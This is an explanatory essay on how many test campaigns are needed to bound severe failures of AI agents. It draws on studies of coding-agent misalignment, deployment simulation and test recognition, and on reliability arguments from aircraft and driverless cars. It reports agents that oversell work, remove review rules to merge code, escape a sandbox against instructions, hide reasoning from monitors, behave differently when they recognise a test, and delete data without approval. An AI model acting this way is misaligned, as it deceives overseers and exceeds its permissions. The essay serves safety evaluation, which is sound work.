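*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published by the AI research organisation Transluce in August 2026, shows that real work is harder to grade than planted failures. Transluce examined about 8,600 sessions of real work by coding agents, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from its own staff. It looked for *overselling*, which means telling the user that work is more complete or better checked than it is, and *monitor evasion*, which means weakening a test or review without permission.

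Claude Opus 5 judged each transcript against a detailed rubric. It counted a case as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences. It had to judge each session at its worst point, so a failure still counted even if it was later repaired. In one session, an agent removed the rule requiring a review, merged its code and then restored the rule.

The judge found monitor evasion in 14.7% of the SWE-chat sessions (severe in 1.9%) and overselling in 34.7% (severe in 1.8%). To keep false alarms out of the severe cases, Transluce revised the rubric after reading flagged sessions, told the judge to treat unclear severity as not severe, and had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue against every severe verdict. These steps make the reported cases more believable, but they also lower the grader's sensitivity, so the true rates may well be higher. That trade-off is reasonable for a study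 of whether such behaviour happens in practice, but a developer who wants an upper bound needs a grader that misses fewer real cases, even if it raises more false alarms.

Some failures were hard to judge even with the whole transcript. When an agent said its code was ready to merge but had never started the required reviews, the judge had to search the entire session to confirm that the reviews were missing. The seriousness of a skipped test often depended on code that the transcript didn't include. A month of office sessions would make both problems worse.

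### Different users, tools and versions

One SWE-chat user accounted for 41 of the severe monitor-evasion cases, almost half of the total. Transluce suggests that this user's instructions contained explicit rules about code review, and an agent can evade a review only if someone has asked for one. Among 3,671 sessions from Transluce's own staff, the severe rate rounded to 0.0%, which means at most one case.

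If a developer had tested only on the staff sessions, the upper confidence bound would have been about 0.13%, even with one severe case. The rate among SWE-chat users was roughly 15 times that. The bound would have been calculated correctly, but for the wrong population. Leong's reworded request changed the failure rate even more, taking one model from no failures in 40 runs to 20 failures in 20 runs.

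More campaigns don't fix this. Suppose 2% of real office campaigns involve something that no test campaign included, such as a new payment tool. The test gives no information about those campaigns, so the developer has to allow for all of them failing:

bound in use = 98% × 0.1% + 2% × 100% ≈ 2.1%

Running 100 times as many campaigns would shrink the first term to about 0.001%, and the total would still be 2%. To bring the total below 1 in 1,000, the developer needs separate evidence that the missing conditions are rare or harmless.

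A new version of a model can cause failures that its predecessor was too weak to cause. OpenAI tested an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, on a public programming contest. It told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions said to post them on GitHub. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI's existing tests had missed failures of this kind, so it paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It now recommends that tests match the length of real tasks.

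A new version of the agent can also make the grader worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A grader that relies on the agent's reasoning may therefore be less sensitive on Astra than it was on Sol, and the developer would have to measure its sensitivity again.

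### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may also behave differently because it can tell that it is in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts from a set of 746 came from a test or from real use. The chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 76% to 89%, where guessing would give 50%. Among each company's closed models, the newest did best.

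This experiment shows that models can tell the difference when asked, but not that they do so unprompted or act on the answer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six models distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in their internal activations. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would not be reliable.

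Test recognition can greatly weaken the bound. Suppose the office agent never fails when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in use. If it doesn't recognise a share a of the test campaigns, recognition works like a loss of sensitivity, and the bound becomes 3/(n × s × a). When a is 10% and the grader is perfect, the developer needs about 30,000 clean campaigns for a bound of 1 in 1,000. If the agent recognises every test campaign, a is zero and no number of clean campaigns can bound the failure rate in use.

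Even that formula is optimistic, because it assumes that a campaign's danger doesn't affect whether the agent recognises it as a test. An email asking the agent to change a supplier's bank details is more dangerous than a lunch invitation, and it also looks more like a test. The agent might therefore recognise exactly the campaigns in which it would otherwise fail. The developer also can't measure *a* by searching the agent's reasoning for remarks about tests, because the agent may recognise a test without writing that down.

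### Deployment Simulation

Tests built from real conversations reduce both problems. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), describe a method that OpenAI uses for this purpose:

1. Take recent conversations between users and the current model, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next response.
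3. Have a grader label the new responses. The share that show a given kind of misbehaviour is the forecast.
4. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The main experiment forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to lying about tools. The researchers registered forecasts before the release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

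When the rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7 of 13. The 13 cases pool three releases, and only four come from the blinded GPT-5.4 forecasts, all of which were correct.

Most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the rate in deployment. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, gives a median error of 1.5-fold. The table shows the five largest errors for GPT-5.4, followed by the largest overestimate. Rates are per 100,000 responses.

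| Behaviour | Forecast | Observed | Observed ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |
| Extremist content | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Claims of real-world experiences | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 0.7 |

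All five errors larger than a factor of two were underestimates, which is the dangerous direction. Multiplying every forecast by four would have covered 19 of the 20 categories. But one miss in 20 is compatible with a miss rate of up to 22%, even if the categories are independent, so a factor of four might not be enough for the next model.

Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and the real software. They separated this cause from changes in what users ask by having GPT-5.4 redo its own real conversations. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do.

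A much simpler forecast assumed that every rate would stay the same as with the previous model. Deployment Simulation was more accurate than this forecast for 11 of the 20 categories, but it was not better overall on the measure the researchers had preregistered, so their main hypothesis failed. It did better where rates had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and was more accurate in 8 of those 11 categories. Developers most need to know about these larger changes, but nobody can identify the affected categories before the release.

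The evidence on test recognition is stronger. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of those in each group of traditional tests. The model seemed to rely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, and a simulated office could easily contain such cues too.

In that comparison, however, GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had started itself. Before a release, the new model has to continue its predecessor's conversations. Li and colleagues found that a transcript carries traces of the model that wrote it, and that regenerating up to nine of its last messages with another model doesn't remove them. The effect may be small in practice, because models rated transcripts from other companies' models as only slightly more test-like than those from their own family.

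### What a single response leaves out

Deployment Simulation regenerates only the next response. For the office agent, the equivalent would be to copy a real agent's memory and mailbox on the last day of the month and let the new version take the next step. The late conditions would be realistic, but the old version would have written the notes, so, as with a prepared state, the result wouldn't show what the new version would have stored in session 1.

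Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their estimates in early experiments. That finding is hard to apply to delayed failures because their graders labelled only the final response of each ChatGPT conversation, and their categories describe faults visible in one response.

The method also can't reliably measure very rare failures. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If the office agent writes ten messages per session, a campaign has 200 messages, and the developer's target of 1 failure in 1,000 campaigns is equivalent to about 1 in 200,000 messages, which is right at that limit.

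New kinds of misbehaviour are a further difficulty because no grader exists for them yet. Williams and colleagues used an automated audit to search about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new kind. They took this as evidence that none occurs more often than about 3 times in 100,000 conversations. This assumes that the audit finds every new kind that appears at least ten times (100% sensitivity). The only evidence for that sensitivity is one known case, the calculator trick, which the audit would have caught before GPT-5.1 came out.

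Rates also drift after release. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI changed the model's instructions. A forecast based on last quarter's conversations may therefore be out of date even if the simulation is perfect.

For agents, the simulation also has to supply the results of tool calls, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff and had another model simulate the tool results. When the simulating model had only basic information, a judge comparing a simulated run with the real one mistook the simulation for the real run 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model could consult the original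 run, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only versions of online services.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes a later use of this method, in which the simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real use inside the company then showed an increase of similar size. This is useful evidence on predicting severe actions by agents, but it concerns the change between two models, and the grader again evaluated only the final turn. The card also reports that OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier ChatGPT forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the simulation had changed too much.

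Outside testers have no access to private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll tried the method on 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were within about a factor of three on average, but the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work than for the rest. They call for public records of long, multi-session work with tools, the kind of data an outside tester of the office agent would need.

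### Replaying whole sessions

Replaying more than one response requires a user who can react. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) points out that a recorded reply such as "yes" or "that one" no longer makes sense if the new agent asks a different question. Testers therefore have a language model play the user.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) does this for whole coding sessions. Its software works out from each recording what the user wanted, what the user would accept, and what prompted each request. For example, if the real user objected when the agent saved a change too early, the simulated user objects only if the new agent also saves a change too early. The researchers tested this by replaying 89 real sessions with two versions of an agent, one told to repeat the actions that had annoyed the user and one told to avoid them.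 The version told to avoid them did better in 66% of comparisons, counting ties as half, so the simulated user reacted in roughly the right way.

The simulated user's replies were less like the real user's over several turns. A judge rated their similarity at 53 out of 100 for a single reply and 45 for three in a row. In 52% of replays, the simulated user asked for extra work that the real user never requested. The study measured how well agents served their users and did not count harmful actions.

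Simulations of customer service have similar gaps. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) found that simulated conversations were substantially longer than real ones. *CARE* had not yet measured how closely its simulated users, conversation lengths and types of failure matched real ones.

None of these systems carries an agent's memory from one replayed session to the next. In a 20-session replay of the office agent's work, small errors by the simulated user could build up in persistent state. An unnecessary request in session 2 might leave a note that changes what the agent does in session 15. The developer could check for this drift by comparing replayed and recorded campaigns at each session, for example on the number of stored notes and payment requests. If the gap grows towards session 20, the test is least realistic in the late sessions, where delayed failures occur.

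## How many campaigns a claim needs, and where testing stops being enough

The office developer's figure of 2,995 clean campaigns assumes a perfect grader and independent campaigns. If the grader catches 80% of severe actions, dividing by this sensitivity raises the number to 3,744. If the developer also runs six campaigns from each scenario template, with a correlation of 0.1 between campaigns from the same template, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5. Multiplying by 1.5 raises the number to 5,616 campaigns, which require 936 templates and 112,320 sessions.

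If the sensitivity were really 60% and the correlation 0.2, the same clean record would give a bound of 0.18%, nearly twice the target. The longer test is also harder for a good agent to pass. An agent that fails in 1 campaign in 10,000 has up to a 36% chance of rejection, compared with 26% in the simple test.

The next table extends the calculation to stricter targets. It assumes that a session takes half an hour and costs $2 to run, that the developer can run 1,000 campaigns at once, and that a template costs $1,000 to build. These prices are invented, but a reader can scale them.

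| Target | Campaigns | Templates | Running time | Cost of sessions | Cost of templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,616 | 936 | 2.5 days | $225,000 | $0.9 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 56,000 | about 9,400 | 24 days | $2.2 million | $9.4 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 5.6 million | about 936,000 | 6.4 years | $225 million | $936 million |

Running 10,000 campaigns at once would cut the 6.4 years to about eight months. Producing the templates is harder, because nobody could write 936,000 genuinely different office scenarios by hand. A language model could generate them, but the scenarios would probably share the model's gaps, which would raise the correlation between campaigns from different templates.

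The first target, 1 in 1,000, still allows a lot of harm in wide use. At that rate, a million campaigns would include about 1,000 with a severe action, and a product with 50,000 users would reach a million campaigns in 20 months if each user averaged one a month. To bound the expected number of failures at one over a given amount of use, the developer needs about three times as many clean test campaigns as there will be campaigns in use, even before any correction.

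### The same limit in aircraft software

Engineers ran into this problem when computers took over critical functions in aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a 1 in 1 billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a failure to 114 years.

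Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to avoid such a long test. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability fell from 98% per input to under 0.1% as programmers removed bugs. If the fitted trend held, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

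Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program, coincident failures were much more common than independence would predict. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as long as testing the whole system. A developer who adds a second model to check the first would also have to show that the two rarely fail together.

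One exception, which could help the office developer, is a system that receives inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If it receives one input a month and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, it would need only about 16 days of testing to reach the aircraft target. A simulated office also compresses a month of work into ten hours under the assumptions above. However, Butler and Finelli caution that slow systems usually take longer to test per input, and that someone has to decide whether each answer is right. Their calculations also assume a constant failure probability. If it changes over time, they say, testers need even more runs, started from states typical of each point in the mission.

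Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from a Bayesian calculation. For an observer with no prior knowledge of a system, if it has run for some time without failing, it has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. The observer would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours to expect an even chance of a billion more.

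Twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they had set any fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that doubts about the test software and the grader then became more important.

A small doubt of this kind can matter a lot when the target is strict. Suppose 10,000 developers each test an agent in their own simulated office. Only 1% of the agents meet the target, and 1% of the simulators have a flaw that hides every failure. Every good agent passes, and the tests are long enough that every bad agent fails unless its simulator has the flaw. Then the 100 good agents and 99 of the 9,900 bad ones pass. An agent that passes has only about an even chance of meeting the target, and running more campaigns in the same simulators won't improve that.

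Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper suggests designing the surrounding system so that safety doesn't depend on extremely reliable software. It cites guidance for the British nuclear industry under which safety-critical software is never credited with a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand, so any further protection has to come from separate safety mechanisms.

The office developer could have the payment system block any payment that has no recorded approval from an employee. The probability of an unauthorised payment is then the probability that the agent attempts one, multiplied by the probability that the block lets it through. Suppose the agent makes at most one attempt per campaign. If 3,688 campaigns contain no attempt and the block stops all of 3,688 test payments, each probability is below 1 in 1,000 at 97.5% confidence, and their product is below 1 in 1 million at 95%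 confidence. A direct test would take 3 million campaigns to show the same. But the test payments have to resemble those the agent would attempt, and campaigns with no attempts provide no examples to copy.

### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure formula, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

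Other claims take much more driving to support. Estimating that death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. To have an 80% chance of showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same comparison for injuries takes 161 million miles.

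One critic asked why Kalra and Paddock's fleet should have only 100 cars, since 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a fleet of 100,000 cars on public roads is already mass use, and Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer can show before that stage.

Later driving data fit their analysis well. The robotaxi company Waymo had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. These differences are too large to be due to chance. But Waymo says it still has too few miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths alone. Even a fleet with a death rate 80% below the human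 one would have only a 55% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death.

The record also shows why a claim has to define its event. Shaban of NBC Bay Area reported that a speeding vehicle hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and that a passenger in another car died. This death counts if the event is any death in a crash involving a driverless car, but probably not if the driverless car has to have caused it. Counting it raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Waymo's own comparison includes crashes regardless of fault.

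In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman calculated that Waymo would need about 20 years to drive 300 million miles, based on the 50,000 paid rides a week it was then giving. That estimate was far too pessimistic because the service grew quickly. Koopman also objected that the calculation assumes software updates never introduce a new defect, and that objection still applies. Waymo pools miles from many software releases because dividing them would leave too few for each. Its comparison also leaves out freeways, and its cities get little snow, so the results don't directly support claims about driving on freeways or in snow.

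### What earlier evidence can add

Developers usually know something about an agent before they test it, and Bayesian inference can combine that knowledge, expressed as a prior distribution over failure rates, with the test results. Suppose the developer treats every campaign failure probability p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean campaigns, the probability of each value is proportional to (1 − p)^n, the chance that an agent with that rate would produce such a record. Scaling the total to 1 gives

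probability density = (n + 1) × (1 − p)^n

probability that p is at most x = 1 − (1 − x)^(n+1)

Setting the second expression to 95% gives a limit of x = 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), which is the ordinary bound with one extra clean campaign. The developer therefore needs 2,994 clean campaigns instead of 2,995. The developer can now say directly that there is a 95% probability that this agent's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but that probability is only as reliable as the prior.

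This prior is very pessimistic, even though it looks neutral. Before the test, it gives the agent only a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting the target. The next table shows how much the answer depends on the choice of prior.

| Belief before the test | Chance of meeting the target before the test | Clean campaigns needed for 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 0.1% | 2,994 |
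| The rate is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 500, with equal probability | 50% | 1,549 |
| The rate is either 1 in 1,100 or 1 in 900, with equal probability | 50% | 14,561 |
| There is an even chance that the agent can never fail; otherwise as in the first row | 50% | 18 |

Three of these developers start with the same 50% confidence, but one needs 18 campaigns and another more than 14,000. A clean record can't show which prior was right. In the last row, almost all the assurance comes from the belief that the agent may be perfect.

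Littlewood and Strigini give an example with a stricter target, in which an observer sees software run for 1,000 hours without failing and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for another million. In the most favourable case they work through, the observer must already have put that chance at 46% before the test.

### Using only part of a prior

*Conservative Bayesian inference*, developed by Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues, reduces the need to specify a full prior. The developer states only the partial prior beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with them.

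Suppose the developer can defend a single statement, that the agent has a probability θ of failing in at most 1 campaign in 10,000. Call that rate e and the target rate t. Agents at or below e are least likely to produce a clean record if they all sit exactly at e. The remaining agents do the most damage to the claim if they all sit just above t, where they miss the target but are most likely to pass by luck. Applying Bayes' rule to this worst case gives

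probability of meeting the target ≥ θ(1 − e)^n / [θ(1 − e)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − t)^n]

The next table gives the number of clean campaigns that brings this to 95% for the office target.

| Confidence before the test in a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean campaigns needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

With this method, the developer has to defend only one number instead of a full prior distribution, and no prior consistent with that number would give a more pessimistic result. The method also uses evidence from before testing, which the ordinary bound ignores. Strigini considers this more realistic than judging a car by its miles alone, because any developer would take precautions that give some confidence in the vehicle beforehand. But Strigini also says that confidence after a period of safe operation still depends heavily on the confidence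 before it. In the last row of the table, the developer already assumes what the test is meant to show, so no testing is required.

Evidence for a θ of 90% is hard to find for AI agents. One possible source is the record of earlier agents built the same way. Littlewood and Strigini apply a rule that goes back to Laplace: if a method has succeeded in all of its n previous uses, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight successes. Here a success is an agent that fails in at most 1 campaign in 10,000, and showing that for one agent takes about 30,000 clean campaigns. The developer would therefore need about 240,000 campaigns on earlier agents to reduce testing of the new one by about 2,200 campaigns.

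If earlier agents have been in use for years, that evidence may already exist. But the new agent must also be similar to them, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software products. Similarity is especially doubtful when a new model can do things its predecessors couldn't. For now, a developer would do better to report the ordinary bound and show separately how a stated prior would change it.

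### Deployment as further testing

In a *staged deployment*, the developer releases the agent to a few users, monitors what happens and then extends the release. Statistically, this is another test, but with real users, mail and software. The developer no longer has to wonder whether the simulated office resembles a real one or whether the agent has recognised it as a test, although the first users may still differ from later ones.

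Real campaigns take a month each and cannot be sped up. With 1,000 employees, the developer would need three months to collect 2,995 campaigns, and longer after correcting for missed failures. Sensitivity may also be lower than in the simulator, because an employee might not notice a misdirected file and privacy rules may stop the developer from reading the mail.

More seriously, failures now hurt people. If the agent's true rate is 1 in 1,000, those 2,995 campaigns will contain about three severe actions on average, unless the developer stops early. For example, NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo car struck and injured a child near an elementary school in January 2026.

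The Bayesian calculation with the uniform prior gives a rough guide to how fast to expand. After n clean campaigns, the probability that the next N are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + N + 1). If the developer moved straight from 2,995 clean simulated campaigns to 5,000 employees, the chance of a first month without a severe action would be only 37%, even if the simulation were perfect. For a 90% chance, the first stage could have about 330 employees. Each later stage could add about a ninth of the number of clean campaigns so far. The uniform prior is pessimistic, so a developer with good evidence could justify going faster.

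A safer first stage would let the agent work on real mail while software holds every payment, deletion and outgoing attachment until an employee approves it. The developer would count each unauthorised attempt as a failure, even though it caused no harm outside the firm. The approvals prevent much of the harm but also change the test, because the agent may store refusals in its memory and behave more carefully later. A stage with no failures is therefore stronger evidence about how the agent behaves with approvals in place than about how it would behave without them.

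Accepting some risk early may be justified. A study by the research organisation RAND, cited by Waymo, found that releasing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones. Strigini notes that such a policy transfers risk between present and future users, which raises an ethical question as well as a statistical one. The argument also depends on a human baseline. Road deaths per mile are well documented, but the office developer would first have to find out how often employees make unauthorised payments or leak documents.

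Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share liability, along with rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini accept that some systems could start with a looser requirement. They would treat this openly as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, so that nobody overstates the technical evidence to justify it.

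### Wording the claim

A reader can check a claim about a low failure rate only if it gives the conditions that produced the number. For the office agent, a full statement after a successful test might read as follows:

> Version 4.1 of the office agent completed 5,616 simulated campaigns of 20 sessions each, starting each campaign with empty memory. We ran six campaigns from each of 936 templates, drawn at random from a larger set based on one firm's mail and expense records. The model, memory software, tools and instructions stayed the same throughout. We counted a failure if the agent made a payment, destroyed records or released confidential material outside the firm without an employee's approval, even if it later reversed the action. The grader combined a program that checked actions against the approval log with a model that read each whole campaign. It reported no failures, and we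 assume it catches 80% of real ones, based on a separate set of known failures. We fixed the number of campaigns in advance, allowed no failures and counted crashed campaigns as failures. No earlier version had taken this test, and we had not used these templates in development. Assuming a correlation of 0.1 between campaigns from the same template, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a failure within 20 sessions is 1 in 1,000. The bound does not cover longer use, other firms, later versions or new tools. It would also be too low if the agent recognised the test and behaved differently as a result.
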